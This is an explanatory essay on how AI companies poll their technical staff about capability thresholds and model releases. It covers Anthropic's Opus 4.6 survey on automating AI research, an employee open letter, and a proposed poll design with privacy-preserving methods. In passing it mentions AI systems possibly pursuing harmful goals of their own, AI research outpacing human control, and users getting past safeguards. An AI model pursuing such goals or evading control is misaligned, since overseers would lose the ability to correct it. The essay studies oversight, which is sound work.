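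The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision on the threshold, which the survey was meant to inform. A different result might not have stopped the release. For a model beyond AI R&D-4, the policy required a security standard that Opus 4.6 already met and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Because Anthropic was uncertain about the threshold, it prepared a report of this kind anyway and published it shortly after the launch.

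### How much zero out of 16 can show

Suppose a share *p* of Anthropic's technical staff would have said yes, and the company picked *n* of them at random. If the staff is large, the chance that all *n* say no is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The usual upper bound, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 16 people the bound is about 17%. If one in six of the staff thought the model could become a replacement, Anthropic would have about a one in 20 chance of picking 16 people who all said no. For the 18 people in the first survey the bound is 15%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of people asked. A company would need 59 people who all said no to bring it below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

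Anthropic did not pick its respondents at random, so these figures understate the real uncertainty. The 17% also depends on accepting the revised answers. The first answers were 5 out of 16, or 31%, with a usual 95% confidence interval of 11% to 59%, which is compatible with a majority of staff saying yes. After Anthropic contacted five people, the result seemed to allow for one in six at most.

The wording of the question could hide further doubts. Anthropic asked whether the probability of a replacement was over 50%, so the result would still have been zero if all 16 respondents had put it at 40%. A 40% chance of crossing a danger threshold would matter a great deal. Anthropic could have detected such doubts by asking each person for a probability.

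### Why a unanimous staff can be wrong

A company could avoid the sampling problem by asking all its staff. It would then know their opinion exactly, but that opinion could still be mistaken. If 16 people judge independently and each has a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are wrong is about four in a billion. But colleagues use the same tools, see the same internal results and talk to each other, so their judgments are not independent. In the extreme case where they all rely on the same evidence, the chance that all 16 are wrong is 30%.

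Anthropic's tests show one way this could happen. In one task, Opus 4.6 sped up a piece of code 190-fold with the company's standard *scaffold*, the software through which a model plans and uses tools, and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic took this as a sign that existing tools might be limiting the model's performance. Staff who had used only those tools could all have underestimated what it would do with better ones. Tools also mattered in the first survey, where most respondents would rather have lost Opus 4.5 than Claude Code.

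Some evidence also supported the staff's view. In the first version of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported that the model had failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Such failures are better evidence than opinions because other people can check them, but the company did not say how many there were.

### Criticisms and Anthropic's reasons

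Anthropic chose both groups of respondents itself, much as the section chiefs chose the voters in 1945. In a footnote to the Opus 4.6 card, it explained that heavy users alone may be a poor sample because their work may be unusually easy to automate, but that people who rarely use a model can't have an informed opinion of it. Both points are reasonable, but Anthropic broadened the group just when it began to rely mainly on the survey, and the change probably made "no" answers more likely. The mean estimate of the productivity gain fell from 220% to 152%, although Opus 4.6 was the newer model, and Anthropic contrasted the lower estimates with earlier surveys of "superusers". It could have published separate results for heavy users and everyone else.

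The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Many presumably own shares in it, and The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public within a year. Researchers may also be reluctant to believe that a machine could do a colleague's job. But staff who worry about automated research might set the bar low so that the company takes precautions early. Outside experts would be free of some of these pressures but would know less about the job.

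Anthropic's thresholds for Opus 4.5 were also lax. The company had decided in advance to rule out AI R&D-4 if fewer than half of the respondents said the model could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate was that it made them less than three times as productive. Eight of the 18 could therefore have said yes and the company could still have ruled it out, even though the respondents were among the people who knew the model best.

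Anthropic set no rule in advance for Opus 4.6. It wrote only that it would expect a model beyond the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" across most or all kinds of work at the company. It is unclear whether five out of 16 would count as many. Five would not have been enough under the earlier rule, since it is fewer than half and the median respondent estimated a doubling of productivity. Anthropic could have reported the first count and reached the same decision.

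The company described both surveys as initial, qualitative measures, said it would like to ask a wider range of technical staff, and predicted that such assessments would become much more ambiguous.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new models, wrote "Yikes" in his post *Claude Opus 4.6* about Anthropic going ahead on the basis of an employee survey. He agreed that Anthropic could release the model with its existing level of protection, but thought its procedure for reaching that conclusion had broken down. He considered every other developer's procedure worse.

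### Later models and other companies

It is unclear whether Anthropic has continued the surveys. The system card for Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, concluded that the model did not exceed the abilities of Anthropic's most capable model. The system card for Opus 5, published in July, said that it was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Such comparisons give the company less reason to survey its staff again, but they depend on how well it assessed the stronger model. It is also unclear whether Anthropic surveyed staff about Fable 5 itself, or about Opus 5.5, released in September.

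OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not seem to have published anything comparable. They may ask their staff privately, but then outsiders cannot check the question or the count.

### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, many more employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon advance too fast for people to understand or control, and that competition pressured each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, or for any company to withhold a particular system.

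By the end of the launch day, 28 July, 1,134 people had signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported a total of more than 1,200 the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison put it at 1,324 on his blog in early August.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day, when it had 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones (24% of the total). A few of the "named" signers used pseudonyms.

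| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Share of signers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes an estimate of the share of employees who signed. The AI researcher Andrew Trask divided slightly later counts of signers by the number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The last figure is probably too high, because some of the Google signers worked in other parts of the company. As with any petition, these percentages do not measure how many employees agreed with the letter.

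The threefold difference between Anthropic and OpenAI does not prove that Anthropic's staff were more worried, either. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders had signed, which may have encouraged others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and both companies endorsed it. Signing was therefore probably safer than criticising an employer, and some people may have signed partly to please theirs. But some employees of both companies signed anonymously, so official support had not removed every reason for caution.

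The signers also disagreed about what should happen next. Of the OpenAI employees Mowshowitz quotes, Dean Ball did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, Leo Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", and another supported the letter but opposed stopping. Mowshowitz thinks the wording was deliberately ambiguous so that all of them could sign, and he approves. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, disliked the vagueness, pointing out that "address emerging risks" could refer to today's security failures or to human extinction. The letter therefore shows that more than 1,300 employees wanted the means to slow AI down, but not that they all wanted it slowed.

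The Irish Times interviewed a dozen employees of AI companies after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the letter, resigned publicly over the dangers of AI. Six of them said that by September some workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. The interviews were too few to establish how common that view was, and no AI company appears to have published how many of its staff would support a pause or oppose a particular release.

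## How AI developers could be polled on a deployment decision

Suppose an AI company with 2,000 technical staff has a new system ready. It can release the system to everyone, release it only to vetted users, delay release until the system passes a named test, or not release it. The company wants to find out which of these options its staff would support.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that many employees of the two companies doubted that anyone could safely release their most powerful models. Mills had more than two dozen sources, but "many" could mean 50 people or 1,000, and a poll would give the number.

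### Published proposals

Nobody seems to have published a plan for polling a company's staff on whether to release a particular system. The online essay *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* comes closest, proposing a survey of staff at seven leading American, British and Chinese developers. Respondents would say whether they would sign a pledge to stop work on advancing AI for some months if enough colleagues at every company did the same, and what might prevent them. Their answers would show whether they would join such a pause, but not which release option they preferred.

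AIWI, a non-profit that works to improve protections for AI employees, runs an anonymous survey of staff at six companies. The questions are about raising concerns, not about releases.

Anthropic has run a larger poll of its staff than the surveys for its system cards. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 1,334 employees answered between 9 and 12 August 2026. Most of the reported questions asked for forecasts, but the poll shows that an AI company can question more than a thousand of its staff in four days.

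The design below is an inference from these examples and from the earlier polls of scientists.

### Who runs the poll, and who is on the list

An outside body, such as a university survey centre, should run the poll with the company's help, because staff may not trust their employer with their answers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. They say the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three also warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

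Without the company's help, an outside pollster would struggle to check who was answering. According to the essay on the pledge, there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work e-mail address. AIWI plans to screen out impostors by asking questions that only insiders could answer and looking for suspicious patterns in how people complete the survey. Even if these checks work, AIWI cannot calculate a response rate, because nobody knows how many employees received the invitation.

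A cooperating company can give the pollster a list of all 2,000 people. The pollster sends each of them a single-use code, records which codes have been used, and stores the answers separately. This is an electronic version of the Californian microbiologists' two envelopes, and it lets the pollster send reminders without knowing how anyone voted.

The list should include everyone who was on the technical staff on a date before the company announced the poll, so that later hiring or dismissals cannot change the result. With only 2,000 people, the pollster can ask everyone, which removes sampling error, and nobody has to wonder why they were chosen. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of the limits that Microsoft developers want to place on AI, sampled 8,000 developers because the company has more than 50,000.

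Persuading people to answer will be harder. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) describes another Microsoft survey, sent to 4,000 developers in August 2026. The paper's figures imply that about 331 of them, or 8%, answered the question it covers. That question was optional, so the survey's overall response rate may have been higher. A company that wants a high response rate should set aside working time for the poll and let the pollster send several reminders.

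### What respondents are told

The scientists polled in Chicago in 1945 had little information about how a demonstration would likely affect Japan. AI staff may also understand only their own part of a system well, so they need a common briefing.

A safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, could form half of that briefing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers begin drafting one when they plan a training run and not release any future system until its safety case has passed internal review. A company that followed this advice would have a draft ready for the poll.

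A safety case is an argument that the system is safe, so the briefing also needs a reply of equal length from employees who doubt it. The briefing should include the test results, known failures, the proposed safeguards and what rival companies have already released. Both sides should check all of it for errors.

Leaving out this background can also affect who answers. One commenter on the *‘AI Emergency Eject Criteria’ Survey*, a form circulated to collect researchers' opinions, warned that it would confuse people new to the arguments about AI risk. Another feared that only people who already knew the subject well would reply.

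The pollster should send the briefing to everyone on the list instead of posting it on a company site that records each visit. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, an opinion piece, claims that companies look for whistleblowers by checking how often each employee opened a leaked document. If that is true, a worried employee might avoid rereading a briefing on such a site.

### The questionnaire

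The questionnaire asks for judgements of fact first, then for preferences.

| Topic | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | If the company released the system to everyone next month, how likely is it that users would get past its main safeguards within 30 days? | 0–100% |
| Serious harm | How likely is it that the system would contribute to at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage within a year of full release? Of release to vetted users? | 0–100% for each |
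| Rivals | If the company does not release the system, how likely is it that a rival will release one of similar ability within six months? | 0–100% |
| Acceptable risk | What is the highest probability of such serious harm at which you would still accept a release? | 0–100% |
| Options | Is each of the four courses of action acceptable to you? | Yes, no or cannot judge, for each |
| Order | Put the four courses in order of preference. | Ranking, with ties allowed |
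| Internal use | If the company does not release the system, should its staff go on using it? | Yes, only for safety research, no, or cannot judge |
| Background | Did you work on this system? Do you own shares in the company? | Yes, no or prefer not to say |

The questions about serious harm and acceptable risk follow the AI Risk Barometer, the survey that asked national security practitioners to estimate a risk and say how much they would accept. Someone who puts the chance of serious harm at 2% and accepts up to 1% opposes release because their limit is very strict. Someone who puts it at 20% and accepts up to 10% does so because their estimate is high, and new test results might change their mind.

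Each option needs a definition, to avoid another argument like the one over "military demonstration". "Vetted users" might mean organisations whose identity and purpose the company has checked. The system might pass the "named test" if 20 outside specialists spend 30 days trying to get past the safeguards and fail. Without such details, one employee might assume a delay of a month and another a delay of years.

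The question about internal use is separate because "no release" could otherwise combine two decisions, as some of the Chicago options did. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An employee who opposes release might also want the company to stop using the system, or might oppose release so that staff could keep studying it.

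*You Shall Not Pass!* tried out its questionnaire on 40 developers and kept it to 10 to 12 minutes. A trial of that size and a questionnaire of that length would also be sensible for a poll on a deployment decision. The pollster should also split the staff randomly in half and show each half the options in the opposite order, to reveal any effect of the order.

### Counting the answers

Suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 staff answer. These are invented results.

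| Option | First choice | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 560 (35%) | 640 (40%) |
| Release to vetted users | 360 (22.5%) | 1,120 (70%) |
| Delay until the test is passed | 280 (17.5%) | 1,040 (65%) |
| No release | 400 (25%) | 480 (30%) |

If respondents could choose only one option, full release would come first and vetted release third. But 70% of them can accept vetted release, and their rankings might show that a majority prefers it to each alternative: by 1,040 to 560 over full release, 920 to 680 over delay and 1,200 to 400 over no release.

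*Approval voting*, in which employees mark every option they find acceptable, is easy to explain and doesn't require them to put the options in order. But it treats an option that someone loves the same as one they can barely tolerate. Rankings show which of two acceptable options people prefer. They take more effort, and the combined results can occasionally go in a circle, so that vetted release beats delay, delay beats full release and full release beats vetted release.

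The best rule is to publish the acceptability of all four options together and name a preferred option only if it beats each of the others. If no option does, the pollster reports no clear preference. The company and the pollster should publish this rule before voting begins, along with how blank answers will be treated. They should also agree that any follow-up will go to people on both sides, which Anthropic does not seem to have done with its survey on Opus 4.6.

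Because 400 of the 2,000 staff did not answer, the poll can only show that between 56% and 76% of all staff find vetted release acceptable, so a majority certainly does. The share who prefer vetted release to delay could be anywhere from 46% to 66%, so its lead is uncertain. An accurate summary would be that most staff accept vetted release, most also accept delay, and vetted release was ahead among those who replied.

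### When to hold it, and who gets the counts

The pollster should write the questions early, ideally while the company is still planning the training run, because nobody will yet know which wording favours which side. Developers should vote after the main safety tests but before the company announces a release date or signs contracts with customers. If the company later changes the safeguards substantially, the result no longer applies to the system it is releasing.

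In 1945 the Chicago results reached Washington late and probably never reached President Truman. To avoid a repeat, the pollster should send the full counts to the chief executive, the board, the staff and an independent body at the same time. An open letter from current and former AI company employees in June 2024 is a precedent for including an independent body. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reports that they wanted an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A poll could use the same channel.

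### Protecting dissent in small teams

Published counts can reveal how people answered even when names are removed. Suppose four members of a five-person team tell their manager that they accepted full release. If the company publishes the team's count as four to one, the manager knows that the fifth person did not. A unanimous count reveals everyone's answer.

Publishing results only for groups above a minimum size, for example 20 respondents, helps keep respondents anonymous, but it isn't enough. If the pollster publishes results for a department of 60 and for two of its teams, with 25 and 30 members, anyone can subtract to get the results for the remaining five people. So the pollster has to check the tables together as well as one at a time. Written comments can also identify people by their style or a detail only they would know, so the pollster should paraphrase the comments.

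AI company employees have already shown that they value anonymity. TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’* notes that every current OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously. AIWI followed six people who had raised concerns under their own names and found that only one still worked for the company in question. Six well-known cases are not a fair sample, but an employee deciding how to answer a poll may still think of them.

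### Randomised response

Some employees may not trust any promise of anonymity. *Randomised response*, a method the statistician Stanley Warner devised in 1965, would protect them even if someone saw their individual answers.

Each person tosses two coins that nobody else sees. If both land tails, which happens a quarter of the time, the person answers yes or no to the statement "I do not oppose release". Otherwise, the person answers yes or no to "I oppose release". Nobody else can therefore tell which statement a "yes" refers to.

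The pollster can still work out the total. Let *π* be the share who oppose release and *λ* the share who say yes. Opponents say yes with probability 0.75 and everyone else with probability 0.25, so

*λ* = 0.75*π* + 0.25(1 − *π*), which gives *π* = (*λ* − 0.25) / 0.5.

If 90 of 200 people say yes, *λ* is 45% and the estimated opposition is (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 40%. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the estimate, is

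√(0.45 × 0.55 / 200) / 0.5 ≈ 0.07, or 7 points.

If 40% of 200 people expressed opposition when asked directly, the standard error would be about 3.5 points and the usual 95% range would be about 33% to 47%. With the coins, the range would be about 26% to 54%. The pollster would need about four times as many respondents to match the precision of the direct question.

The protection is only partial, because a suspicious manager would still learn something from a yes. In this example, someone who says yes has a two in three chance of being an opponent, compared with 40% for the staff as a whole. If the pollster changed the odds so that people answered the first statement with probability 0.6, the chance that a yes came from an opponent would fall to one half, but the standard error would rise to almost 18 points.

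The loss of accuracy is much smaller when the pollster asks the whole staff. If 1,600 people answer, the coin tosses add a standard error of only about 2 percentage points to the result for those people.

Respondents also have to follow the instructions. If one in ten says no to be safe, whatever the coins show, opposition that is really 40% will appear to be about 31%. Real coins are better than a random number generated on a company computer, because the employer might be able to record the number.

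### List experiments

A *list experiment* also hides individual answers. The pollster randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I would like more meeting-free days", and the other sees the same four plus "I oppose release". Each respondent reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, the difference of 0.4 implies that 40% oppose release.

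This method is easier to understand than randomised response and needs no coins, but it is less precise. With 100 people in each group and a typical standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the standard error would be about 14 percentage points, twice that of the example with the coins. Somebody who agrees with all five statements also has to answer "five", which reveals their opposition. The harmless statements therefore need to be chosen so that hardly anyone will agree with all of them or reject all of them.

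In a 2016 study, Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro tested both methods against a real vote, Mississippi's 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion amendment. Some voters did not like to admit that they had opposed the amendment, and direct questions substantially understated the vote against it. List experiments came closer to the official count, and randomised response was among the most accurate methods.

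That result favours randomised response for the AI company, but only for one yes-or-no question, because neither method can easily handle a ranking of four options. Randomised response would work well as a check on direct polling. Half of the 1,600 respondents could answer a direct anonymous question about whether they oppose release, and the other half could answer the same question by randomised response, using coins. A gap of more than about 8 points between the two estimates of opposition would suggest that staff were hiding their views from the pollster.

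### When discussion helps

In the poll described so far, people answer separately. They might judge better after hearing one another's evidence. For example, a security specialist may know how testers got past a safeguard, and a colleague who works with hospitals may know what patients would lose if deployment were delayed.

In the *Delphi method*, experts answer anonymously, and an organiser sends them a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them. They can then revise their answers, usually over two or more rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method in the 1950s at RAND, an American research institute, and used it to estimate how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the evidence in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were generally more accurate than ordinary discussion groups or an average of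 people's separate first answers.

*Deliberative polling*, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, takes place in person or online. A random sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced material, discusses it in small moderated groups, questions experts from different sides and then answers the questionnaire again. In eight such polls for Texas electricity companies in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. These results show that discussion can change minds, but not that the new opinions were better.

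Agreement after discussion can also come from conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. About a third of their answers followed the actors, but far fewer did when they wrote them privately. Anonymity does not remove the pressure entirely. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and his colleagues reported that students who saw others' estimates of factual quantities gave more similar answers without becoming more accurate as a group. The organiser can also steer people. When Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant inserted a false group rating into a Delphi study around 1970, participants moved their own ratings towards it.

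Discussion can also make the views of like-minded people more extreme. In 2005 Cass Sunstein and two colleagues had residents of a liberal Colorado city and residents of a conservative one discuss subjects such as climate change in separate groups. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their anonymous answers. Staff at an AI company have chosen the same employer and often share a view of the technology, so discussion may make their views more extreme too.

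The company should collect everyone's private answers first and treat them as the main result. It could then invite 200 randomly chosen people to a deliberative round, with no one in the same group as their manager, and publish their answers from before and after the discussion. The Delphi method suits the factual questions, provided the organiser circulates the reasons for unusual answers as well as the median answer. It is less suitable for preferences, because answers may converge only because people in the minority are tired of explaining their views.

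### Objections to polling developers

Employees may profit from a release. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion, so even a small shareholding could be valuable. The pollster can compare the answers of people with and without shares, as Seitz's critics could have compared insiders and outsiders on missile defence. A difference would not prove that money influenced the answers, because people who trust the company may be more willing to hold its shares. But opposition from people who could profit from a release deserves extra attention.

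A poll could also leak. Holding one means telling 2,000 people about a system that some of them may not have known existed, and a listed company has to be careful with news that could move its share price. The briefing can leave out technical secrets and describe dangerous abilities in general terms. Information also leaks without a poll. AIWI counted sixteen cases in a year in which insiders anonymously took safety concerns to journalists. Some of them might have preferred an official poll if they knew the results would reach the board.

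Employees who expect the poll to sway the company have a reason to exaggerate. The pollster should therefore report the median as the main figure for probabilities, with the full spread beside it, because a few extreme answers barely move the median. The pollster can also check some forecasts later, such as whether users got past the safeguards within 30 days, and publish how accurate the staff were. This will not stop someone determined to skew the poll, but it gives future readers a reason to trust or discount the answers.

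Executives might hold several polls and mention only the one they like. An outside body can prevent this by announcing each poll before voting opens and publishing the counts on a fixed date, whatever the result. Companies should also hold a poll before every major release, so that they can't hold one only when they expect support.

The objection about standing is harder to answer. Most people a release might harm do not work for the company, and developers' views can differ from the public's. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares how far AI researchers and the public agree that developers should never build AI that has experiences of its own. On a scale where zero is neutral and negative numbers mean disagreement, the researchers averaged −0.70 and the public +0.20.

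Staff can provide evidence about risks that others cannot see, but no polling method can give them the right to decide for everyone else. The pollster could give a random sample of the public the same briefing and preference questions, and publish the two sets of answers side by side. If the staff accepted a release that the public rejected, the company could not claim that the staff poll gave it permission.

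### Should the result be public?

The best argument for publishing the poll's results is that outsiders already hear claims about staff opinion that they cannot check. A company can say that its employees support a release, and a journalist can report that many do not. Published counts would let readers check both claims. Regulators would also learn of widespread doubts before a release instead of from a resignation afterwards.

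However, if the results were published, staff would know that their answers could affect the share price, help a rival or embarrass their friends, and some would answer with press coverage in mind. A company that feared bad publicity would probably stop polling its staff. A private poll may therefore prevent more harm, if it gives executives an honest warning that they would not otherwise get.

Delaying publication would solve much of this problem. The board, the staff and the independent body would receive the counts at once, and the public would see them after the company had made its decision, perhaps within 30 days. Executives would still know they would have to explain any decision that went against their staff. If the counts showed widespread fear of imminent harm, the independent body should be able to tell regulators immediately.

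### Should it be binding?

Brookings observes that perhaps no single employee could stop the release of a new model they thought too risky, because a company's leaders control the budget. Competition pushes those leaders towards release even when they have doubts. A binding vote would let the people who know the system best resist that pressure together, and it would make a company's safety promises easier to believe.

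A binding staff vote would give power to employees whom neither the public nor the shareholders elected, and who would not be accountable for the result as directors are. Managers could hire supporters before a vote. Staff would have more reason to answer strategically, and the company might use the result to deflect blame after an accident. A majority could also vote for a release that the safety team had good reason to oppose.

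Staff could also gain power through labour organisations. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that a union or a looser "research council" could press companies to keep their safety commitments, and that deals between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies. The Irish Times reports that AI companies were worried about antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to pause. But the essay acknowledges that legally recognised unions have to concentrate on workplace conditions, so a dispute about a release might fall outside their role. A union's demand also does not show what all the staff want. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2026 two unions sought recognition for about 1,000 people linked to Google DeepMind's London office, before any vote among its general employees.

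The strongest version of a binding poll could delay the company's plan but could not force a release or cancel a safety check. If, for instance, a third of the 2,000 staff called the company's chosen option unacceptable, the company would have to wait 30 days while the board reviewed the decision and replied to the objections in writing. The threshold should be a share of everyone on the list, 667 people in this case, so that a small group could not cause a delay when few people respond.
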